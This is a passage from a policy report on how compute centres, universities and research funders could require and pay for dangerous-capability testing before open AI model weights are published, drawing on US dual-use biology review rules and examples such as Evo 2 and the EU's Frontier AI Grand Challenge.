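3. The centre reserves some of the allocation for testing.
4. The team submits a test report before it moves the final weights off the machine for publication.

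The reserved hours would be a very small share of an allocation. Four fine-tuning attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model, as in the $100,000 minimum test, would take about 1,400 chip-hours. Reserving 0.1% of a 7-million-hour allocation would provide 7,000 hours, five times what the attacks need. The allocation would not pay for the specialists, though.

Allocations under EuroHPC's AI research call last six months, so a team whose training overran could spend its testing hours on training or lose them when the allocation ended. The centre should keep those hours separate and let the team use them after training finishes. Early notice would help outside testers plan. EuroHPC's peer review for its largest "extreme scale" projects takes six months, according to Pelegrin, so an evaluator could hear about a model long before it is trained.

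Testing also has to be part of the approved project. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans any activity outside the scope of the award, so a team that decided only after training to test a model's hacking ability might technically need new permission. Researchers must get written approval from an ethics committee before handling material meant to radicalise people. Testing whether a model can write terrorist propaganda would probably need the same approval.

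To keep a model's weights on its machine, a centre would have to block large transfers in advance, because monitoring would detect them too late. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model is a 140-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in about two minutes. The University of Bristol already reserves the right to halt transfers to protect the machine, other users' data or its own legitimate interests. An explicit clause on untested models would be better than relying on a broad reading of that wording, and the university can add one by posting a new version of its terms.

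However, a complete ban on copies would be a mistake. Isambard-AI doesn't back up users' data, and its terms make users responsible for their own backups, so under a ban one storage failure could destroy months of work. Users also can't run work above "OFFICIAL", the lowest British security classification, so a government evaluator with secret test questions would need to take the weights elsewhere. The centre should allow one secure backup at a named institution, and copies for approved testers. These copies would increase the risk of a leak, but far less than publishing the model would.

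### Objections

Few centres employ anyone who could tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but they don't need that expertise to check that the report covers the promised tests and that the named person has approved the release. They can send worrying results to a public evaluator. Still, the condition would be better at ensuring that testing happened than that it was good, because a team could satisfy the centre with a complete report on weak tests, and public evaluators have little spare capacity.

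A centre's control also ends once the weights are public. It could refuse the team more computing time, which would matter to the Apertus developers, who plan regular updates, but not to a project like BigScience, which finished its model and dissolved. The University of Bristol can sue users who cause it loss by breaching its terms, but a lawsuit would come too late. The only good reply to this objection is to do the tests before release.

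Most university teams couldn't avoid a public center's testing requirement by renting chips from a commercial cloud. At $3 an hour, 7 million chip-hours would cost $21 million, and few universities could afford even half that. A rich nonprofit might, and Ai2's recent award already gives it other computing to use. Decentralized networks don't apply to public centers at all. The most independent developers could therefore avoid the requirement. Empire AI could still adopt it, since its exemption from New York's RAISE Act doesn't stop it from setting its own terms.

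Splitting a run between several public machines is easier to deal with. Every applicant would have to state the model's total compute, wherever the training took place, and a false answer would be grounds for ending the allocation. Centers could compare applications for the largest projects. An applicant would also have to persuade scientific reviewers that part of a training run was worth funding, which would be hard to do without disclosing the rest.

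The most serious objection is that reviewers would gain power over research. Officials who disliked a project could call its test plan inadequate, or delay the report until a rival had published. The risk is greater where one government department controls most of a country's AI computing, as in Britain. Universities could also complain that they faced a condition that Alibaba and Meta did not. That complaint is easier to answer, because the public would be giving a university computing worth millions of dollars and can reasonably ask for something in return.

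A precise, published list of tests would leave far less room for prejudice than EuroHPC's existing rules, which let reviewers reject a proposal they consider untrustworthy or contrary to EU values. Centres should keep the test plan out of the scientific scoring, so that reviewers can't use it to lower a project's ranking. They should also set a deadline for responding to the report, perhaps 30 days. After that the team could publish, unless an independent evaluator had identified a specific danger and explained it to them in writing.

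## Could universities review model releases as they review dual-use research?

American universities already review some biology projects for the harm that outsiders could do with the results. They could use much the same procedure for AI models, in which researchers screen their own projects, a university committee examines the risky ones, and the funder can withhold its money. But the current federal policy, issued in July 2026, hardly covers purely computational work. A committee would also need people who can test models. It would have to review the finished model as well as the plan, because nobody can tell from a training plan exactly what a model will be able to do.

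### How dual-use review works

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. The American rules go back to 2012, when scientists published experiments that made a deadly but poorly transmissible pathogen spread more easily, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) introduced regular reviews of federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two more policies followed, in 2014 and 2017. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) then combined all three and widened their scope.

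Under the 2024 policy, a project fell into Category 1 if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes (such as a pathogen that resists treatment), and someone could use the results to pose a significant threat with little or no further work. Category 2 covered research likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

The review had four steps:

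1. The lead researcher compared the project with the lists and told the funder if it might qualify.
2. If the funder was interested, a university committee of at least five people decided whether the project belonged in either category.
3. The committee and the researcher weighed the risks and benefits, and drafted a plan for reducing the risks, including how to communicate the results.
4. The funder decided whether the benefits justified the risks. Category 2 projects also went to a panel of officials from outside the office that would pay for the work.

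The risky experiments could not start until the funder approved the plan. The university had 90 days after classifying the project to submit the plan, and the funder was supposed to respond within another 90. Most projects that reached the committee could presumably go ahead in some form, since under the policy, classifying research as risky did not necessarily mean stopping it or keeping it secret. A university that ignored the rules could lose federal money for that project and for its other life-science research.

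### The 2026 replacement

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave them 120 days. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

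The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and that could seriously harm society. Work with a smaller but real chance of such an outcome can still receive federal funding if a single federal review body finds that it falls outside the ban. There is no longer a list of agents, so the policy can cover research on any pathogen.

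Lead researchers must now state in writing whether each life-science proposal meets either definition, and a university official must certify the application. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, adds that universities could face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements.

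Much of this system was still being set up in late 2026. The federal body was due by 18 October and the university committees by mid-January 2027. The policy gives two different deadlines for agencies' guidance, one in November and one in January. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had already paused some work, which would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

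### What the policies require for computational models

The 2024 policy came closest to covering a model release. It encouraged but did not require universities to oversee computational research, whoever paid for it, if the work could produce a model that directly enabled the design of a new biological agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers were to consider the right questions, namely whether the research should happen at all and how to share its results and data.

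The 2025 order does not mention computational models. The 2026 policy drops the earlier encouragement and does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a federal list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

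The argument for leaving computational work alone is reasonable, but it is much stronger for a private model than for a published one. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and the policy applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to make the organism in a laboratory. But a stranger who downloads a published model's weights may have no federal funding to lose. The remaining barrier would be the companies that make DNA to order. The 2025 order also called for stricter screening of their customers' purchases, and in November 2026 Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

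The exception for listed foreign institutions produces an odd result. Two American universities could publish a powerful biological model without any review under the policy. If they added a partner at a listed Chinese institution, the project could not receive federal life-science money, even though that institution could download the finished model.

### Applying the steps to a model release

A university could adapt each step without waiting for the federal government:

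| Step | Dual-use biology | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An experiment likely to make a pathogen more dangerous | More than 10^24 operations of training compute, or training on hazardous biological data |
| Self-screening | The lead researcher's written statement | A statement of the compute, the data and any model the team starts from |
| Committee review | At least five life scientists | Specialists in machine learning, biosecurity and cybersecurity, some from outside the project |
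| Mitigation plan | Changes to the experiment, laboratory security, care over communication | Data filtering, tests before and after modification, secure storage of the weights |
| Publication | Limits in the plan, and possibly extra checks by a journal | A named person's decision to release, delay or withhold the weights |

The most important choice is what triggers a review, and biology policies show why it is difficult. A list of pathogens is easy to apply but misses anything not on it, while a rule based on possible consequences covers more but is harder to interpret. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the 2026 policy's vague wording would add to the confusion.

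A rule covering any model that "could help someone make a weapon" would include nearly every large model or almost none, depending on who read it. A simple list would be a better way to decide which projects go to the committee, leaving the harder judgement about consequences to its members. The list would need updating as training methods improved, and it would have to include small modifications of powerful models, which can be dangerous without using much compute.

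Researchers who screen their own projects have a reason to find them harmless. Random audits would help a little. If the federal body audited a quarter of negative statements, a researcher who filed four false ones would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75^4). But an audit after publication would come too late, so for a large model, someone other than the developer should check the statement before the weights are released.

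### Where the comparison breaks down

A virologist usually knows what an experiment is meant to do. Both the 2024 and 2026 policies include a test of whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and experts often have some basis for judging this when the proposal is to change a known virus. Language model developers, by contrast, try to improve thousands of abilities at once. Experts can guess roughly how strong a model will be from its compute and data, but not whether it will be able to correct a mistake in a particular laboratory procedure.

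A committee should therefore review a model twice, once before training and again when the test results are in. The biology rules offer a precedent for handling risks that emerge between the two reviews. Under the 2026 policy, researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell their funder within 24 hours. A model's developers could test saved copies during training and likewise stop if a score passed a threshold set in advance.

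Expertise is a harder problem. The 2026 policy requires university committees to have at least five members who know the life sciences. These members could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus was correct, which matters because fluent advice is often wrong. An analysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, summarized by Homeland Security News Wire, found that language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study. But few life scientists would know how to remove a model's refusals or tell whether the testers had tried hard enough.

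Small institutions may have neither kind of expert. The 2024 policy let them use a commercial committee or one at a neighbouring university, an option that the 2026 text doesn't repeat. Shared committees would suit AI models well because a typical university trains large models so rarely that its own committee would get little practice. A regional committee might review several a year, and independent nonprofits and volunteer groups could use it too.

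Universities shouldn't simply assign reviews of model releases to their existing ethics boards. In the United States, institutional review boards protect the people who take part in research, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying research findings. The victims of a misused model would almost certainly not have been research subjects. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review to consider such wider harms. Biosafety committees are a closer match, but they mostly deal with containing organisms in laboratories. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to strengthen them and extend their rules to all biohazards, which presumably would not include model weights.

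Projects that involve several institutions are easier to review if they have a grant. Under the 2024 policy, the university that received the federal award had to tell the funder about risky work and make sure its partners followed the same rules. A consortium like OpenGPT-X, whose grant agreement set each partner's role, could adopt that arrangement. BigScience's volunteers joined through an online form, so no university had a contract that would let it impose a review on the rest. If each university had reviewed only its own members' contributions, nobody would have examined the whole model.

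The biggest difference is that an open-model team wants to end its project by publishing the thing that might be dangerous. A dangerous pathogen can stay in a secure laboratory while its makers publish a paper that leaves out sensitive details. Under the 2024 policy, universities had to account for such organisms and destroy them when they were no longer needed. Annual reviews and the threat of losing a grant do little good once a model is public, so the committee must finish its work before the upload.

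Timing could then cause conflict. The two 90-day periods in the 2024 policy add up to about six months, which is about as long as open models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones at hacking. By the end of the review, another developer might have published a comparable model. A committee for models would need to work faster or do most of its work during training.

### Does dual-use review work?

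There is little direct evidence that dual-use review prevents accidents or attacks. Incidents that never happened can't be counted, and universities keep many details of risky projects confidential. The 2026 policy will require the federal body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, which may eventually help. For now, most evidence concerns how much research the rules cover and how hard they are to follow.

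Coverage has been patchy. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, written while the government was reviewing its earlier policies, found substantial gaps in them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping documents, some binding and some only guidance, and some limited to particular pathogens or federally funded work. Privately funded research remains a gap. The 2025 order asked for a strategy on research without federal money, but the 2026 policy states that stopping all such work would take new legislation. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that not doing so could affect their chances of funding later.

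A model-review system based on the biology rules would not cover a privately funded nonprofit or a decentralized network, just as those rules do not cover a private laboratory.

It is unclear how consistently committees judge similar projects. The 2026 policy lets the White House science office check a sample of studies for differences between funding agencies, so its drafters evidently expected some inconsistency. Mondaq says the most difficult distinction is between a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which rules out funding, and the mere potential for one. Two careful committees could easily classify the same experiment differently. Committees reviewing models could reduce this problem by using the same tests and publishing the scores that would delay a release.

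The burden on biologists is considerable. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members that preparing for the 2024 policy meant identifying all their active and upcoming federally funded research that needed review, including previously exempt work with small amounts of toxins. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring universities that receive federal life-science money to check every life-science project. If each check took an hour, a university with 2,000 projects would need about a year of one person's working time, most of it spent on harmless projects.

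Reviewing models would be a much lighter workload than reviewing dual-use research, since even a leading university releases very few models trained with more than 10^24 operations. The main expense would be testing the models, which dual-use committees don't have to do.

On this record, the case for copying the dual-use review system depends more on its sensible order of steps than on proof that it has prevented harm. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should reflect the risks of AI while recognizing the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. That seems right for biological models, because people who understand the danger already sit on the review committees.

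### Evo 2

Evo 2 would be a good test case for such a committee. The nonprofit Arc Institute built it with researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere and released it openly in February 2025. It reads and generates DNA sequences, so the EU's compute criterion would not normally cover it.

Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and reported that the model performed poorly on them. It is unclear whether an independent committee reviewed that decision. The federal dual-use rules do not appear to have required a review, since the 2024 policy had not yet taken effect and its clause on models was voluntary.

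Leaving out the data is close to what biologists must do under the 2026 policy, which is to change a risky experiment so that the dangerous result never arises. It was a sensible precaution, and the developers deserve credit for taking it voluntarily. Later research found that fine-tuning on viral genomes can partly undo the exclusion, but anyone who wants to misuse the model still has to know how to do this and do the extra work.

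A committee of virologists might well have approved the original plan. The virologists could have advised on which viruses to exclude, and the test results would have looked reassuring. A member who knew machine learning would probably have asked how much data and computing it would take to undo the exclusion. The committee could then have decided whether the remaining protection was enough, given how useful the model would be to other biologists.

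That test raises a dual-use problem of its own, because it deliberately creates a more dangerous model. The committee should approve it in advance, limit who can use the modified copy and make sure the testers delete it afterwards. The rule about destroying dangerous organisms does apply here, because the testers control every copy.

### Managed access to biological models and data

A developer can offer managed access to a biological model instead of publishing its weights or withholding them entirely. Approved researchers then use the model for stated purposes, either through a website or by receiving the weights under a contract. Website access gives the developer more control, but the developer has to pay for servers indefinitely, which is difficult for a project with a two-year grant.

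Managed access would be most useful for a version of a model trained on human viruses. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to want one, and Evo 2 is less useful to them because it excludes those viruses. A university could publish the version without human viruses for everyone and host the other for laboratories whose own committees had approved the work. The university would need a fast procedure for emergencies. The 2026 policy allows a 30-day expedited review of risky experiments during a declared outbreak, but even that could be slow for someone who only wants to run a model.

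Controlling the data is harder. Many viral genomes are already in public databases, so a new restriction would inconvenience honest researchers more than it would stop a determined misuser. Restrictions make more sense for new and unusually revealing data, such as measurements of which changes make a virus more dangerous. A committee could identify such data before it is published, while a restriction could still be effective.

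Someone also has to decide who should get access. A university email address is easy to check but is weak evidence of a person's intentions, and requiring one would exclude capable scientists at small companies or in countries with few well-known institutions. It would be better for reviewers to ask applicants what they plan to do and who supervises their work, and to give a reason for any refusal. Even a fair system would lose most of its value if another developer published an equally capable model without restrictions, so universities would need to agree on which biological models to restrict, preferably before any of them trains one.

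## Could funders require and pay for testing?

Funders could require testing and pay for it, and the cost would usually be tiny compared with the grant. Ten minimum tests at about $100,000 each would take less than 1% of the $152 million that Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Ai2 in 2025. But large funders of open models don't appear to require a dangerous-capability evaluation before release. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge comes closest. Its winner must comply with the AI Act, which may require testing for dangerous capabilities, depending on how the winner designs its model.

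### How a grant condition works

A funder can require a test plan in its call for proposals, so that every applicant has to write one and work out what the testing will cost. Reviewers can reject a weak plan or ask for a better one. The funder then writes the plan into the award contract and ties payments to its milestones. A team with a $10 million grant might receive $8.5 million during training and the last $1.5 million only after delivering a full test report. If the team published the weights before delivering the report, it would lose the final payment and perhaps its chance of another grant.

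The funder has to hold some money back until the end, because reclaiming a grant after a release is slow and comes too late.

A grant condition can bind developers the law doesn't cover, because they agree to it when they accept the money. Nobody has to decide whether a free upload is commercial or whether a hospital's income counts as revenue. The condition could cover a nonprofit far below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, a New York university doing exempt academic research, or a model like Apertus that falls short of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A funder can also set its own compute threshold and change it in the next call for proposals. But the condition binds only those who sign, so the lead institution has to include it in its agreements with partners.

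Many funders already ask applicants how their work will affect society. NSF, for example, judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms, since funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit. An applicant who volunteers how criminals might use a model could lose to a rival who doesn't mention misuse. Requiring a test plan from every applicant would remove that disadvantage.

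### What existing awards require

NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Ai2's project to build fully open models for American scientists. It is unclear whether the award's terms require any safety testing. Testing would probably be an allowable cost, because US federal rules generally let recipients spend grant money on whatever is necessary and reasonable for the funded project. Ai2 would still be wise to include a biosecurity specialist's fee in the approved budget.

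A testing requirement would be easier to attach to NSF's half of the support than to Nvidia's. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's share as technology, resources and expertise, which can be used to run tests but not to pay an outside specialist. Some of the chips are already running, so Nvidia can't hold those back until Ai2 submits a report.

The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, reviews the ethics of the projects it funds. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the review under the previous programme, which had broadly the same steps. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. After the scientific evaluation, at least two independent experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious or complex cases received a fuller assessment.

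The review is well timed because reviewers can change a project before it gets any money. But it starts with the applicant's own account of the risks, and no model exists yet to test. The review does not appear to require dangerous-capability evaluations later. Horizon Europe generally reimburses costs necessary for the project, so tests in the agreed work plan should qualify.

OpenEuroLLM, the EU-funded consortium, promises models that comply with EU rules and says it will publish its testing code and evaluation metrics, which would let outsiders repeat its tests. However, a project devoted to European languages could keep this promise by testing only how well its models translate and answer questions, and it is unclear whether its grant requires any testing related to weapons or hacking.

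Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, clearly considers testing worth paying for. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for research proposals, it argues that the science of measuring what models can do is underdeveloped. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving, besides paying researchers to invent better tests, also requires grantees to test their own models before release.

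### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC offered one team up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train an open model. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) gives the minimum size as 400 billion parameters, while the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) more loosely calls for computational capacity "equivalent to" at least 400 billion. Both favour a mixture-of-experts design.

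Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the AI Act will require safety tests. Assuming 15 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

| Total parameters | Design | Parameters used on each token | Training compute (FLOP) | Over the EU's 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | Dense | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 400 billion | Mixture of experts | 40 billion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
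| 500 billion | Dense | 500 billion | 4.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 500 billion | Mixture of experts | 50 billion | 4.5 × 10^24 | No |

With that much data, a model crosses the threshold if it uses more than about 111 billion parameters on each token:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.11 × 10^11

The winner, a consortium called EUROPA, plans a model with about 500 billion parameters, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). The amount of training data is uncertain, but 15 trillion tokens is a reasonable guess, since the consortium's leader, the Italian company Domyn, trained a much smaller model on 13 trillion. With that much data, the model would have to use more than 22% of its parameters on each token to cross the threshold.

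The promise to comply with the AI Act could therefore mean a full set of evaluations or little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The challenge encourages the design more likely to avoid the tests, but it also asks for a model that outperforms the state of the art. If EUROPA built one, the Commission would have good grounds to designate it as posing systemic risk, whatever its compute. Somebody would first have to measure the model's abilities, preferably before anyone could download it. A clause requiring the tests directly would be much simpler, but the Commission's launch notice doesn't mention one.

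Domyn would probably be the model's provider because it is the coordinator. The rules required a private company to lead and made academic partners optional. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) names Domyn as the leader. Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization also belong to the consortium. The Commission chose the winner and helped supply the computing, but it isn't releasing the model as its own.

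Domyn can afford to test the model. CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?* reports that Domyn has raised $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, to build its own supercomputer. That machine also weakens EuroHPC's leverage as funder, because Domyn might be able to finish the model on it if EuroHPC cut off access. EuroHPC has no final cash payment to withhold either, since the prize is computing time. It would also be hard to add a major new condition now. Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026) reported in October that training had begun and that Domyn planned to present the model in June 2027.

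### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University has tried withholding grant money until a review is finished. Its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began requiring an Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Applicants write a short statement about the harm their project could do to society and how they will reduce it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year.

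HAI first picked the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two faculty members then reviewed each one, including one who knew the general field and one who brought a different perspective. They scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel could approve a project, ask the researchers to respond or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. HAI made the final decision but released no money until the review ended.

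The panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey afterwards. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those the panel had asked to respond. All were willing to go through the review again, though some only if HAI required it.

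These results are encouraging but fairly weak. Twelve projects didn't answer, and nobody had surveyed participants beforehand. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. In follow-up interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a specific part of their research that had changed.

The panel was also more lenient than a review of a powerful model should be. One team wanted to build AI models that analyse remote-sensing data for environmental work. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use the models for surveillance, but made the marginal-risk argument that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panellists pointed out that the team was assuming other data would be more attractive to these governments, but let the project proceed without requiring a reply.

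Stanford's panel reviewed plans, and researchers received the money before most of the work began. A funder of AI models should keep that early review because some decisions are hard to undo. One Stanford researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice about collecting data because the data had already been collected. A team that learns after training that it should have filtered its data has the same problem, but at much greater expense. The funder also needs to hold back some money until it sees test results for the finished model.

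Researchers have at least proved willing to tolerate the review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), Waeiss, Huang and colleagues from the Stanford group urged NSF to promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking.

### Ways to pay for the tests

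The easiest option is for funders to reserve part of each grant for testing and bar the team from spending it on training. Any funder could do this in its next call for proposals. But each developer would hire its own testers, and a team in a hurry to publish has little reason to choose demanding ones.

Several funders could instead pay into a shared evaluation fund, which would employ specialists to test any model its members had supported. The specialists would get regular practice, and hazardous test questions could stay in one secure place. The fund could also accept models from volunteer groups with no grant. A new public-private laboratory in Europe would be a good place to start. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of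 2027. One per cent of that funding would pay for about 100 minimum tests.

The closest example of a fund that pays for testing is the AI Safety Fund, described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It supports independent safety research, including research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, but that is different from testing each model before release. The Frontier Model Forum is also an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a fund that tests free models shouldn't depend on companies that sell competing ones.

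A funder could also withhold its final payment until the developer publishes its test results. Outsiders would then get evidence that many developers now do not publish. The payment must not depend on good results, or teams would choose easy tests. A team that decides not to release its model should still get the full amount. For biology tests, the funder should accept a public summary and read the full report in private.

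Public funders already pay in stages. SPRIND (2026), a German innovation agency, is giving AI teams €125 million over 24 months in three stages. A funder could also require a test report before a team moves to the next stage. The main risk is to small nonprofits, which may be unable to pay their staff while they wait for a large final payment. The funder should therefore pay for the testing in advance and hold back a smaller sum.

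The best arrangement is probably a shared fund to hire the specialists, with a modest final payment that depends on the report. Until such a fund exists, a budget line for testing is much better than nothing.

### Funders' own incentives

Funders want releases that people will notice. The Commission has presented EUROPA as proof that Europe can compete with the best, so a delay over safety would embarrass the people who chose it. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing the AI Act against EUROPA's provider. An independent fund would help, because its staff wouldn't have promised to deliver a model by a particular date.

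When a project has several backers, each may assume that another has checked the tests. NSF could assume that Nvidia, with its technical staff, was checking Ai2's models, while Nvidia assumed that a government agency would. The award should name one funder to receive the report, and the others should release their last contributions only after that funder confirms in writing that the testing is complete.

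Donors of computing power could set the same terms in their contracts. But a chip company benefits when more people run open models, so it has less reason than a public agency to slow a release. Networks that pay participants in tokens may have no grant agreement. Covenant-72B's contributors earned cryptocurrency for improving the model, and no funder withheld payment until someone tested it.
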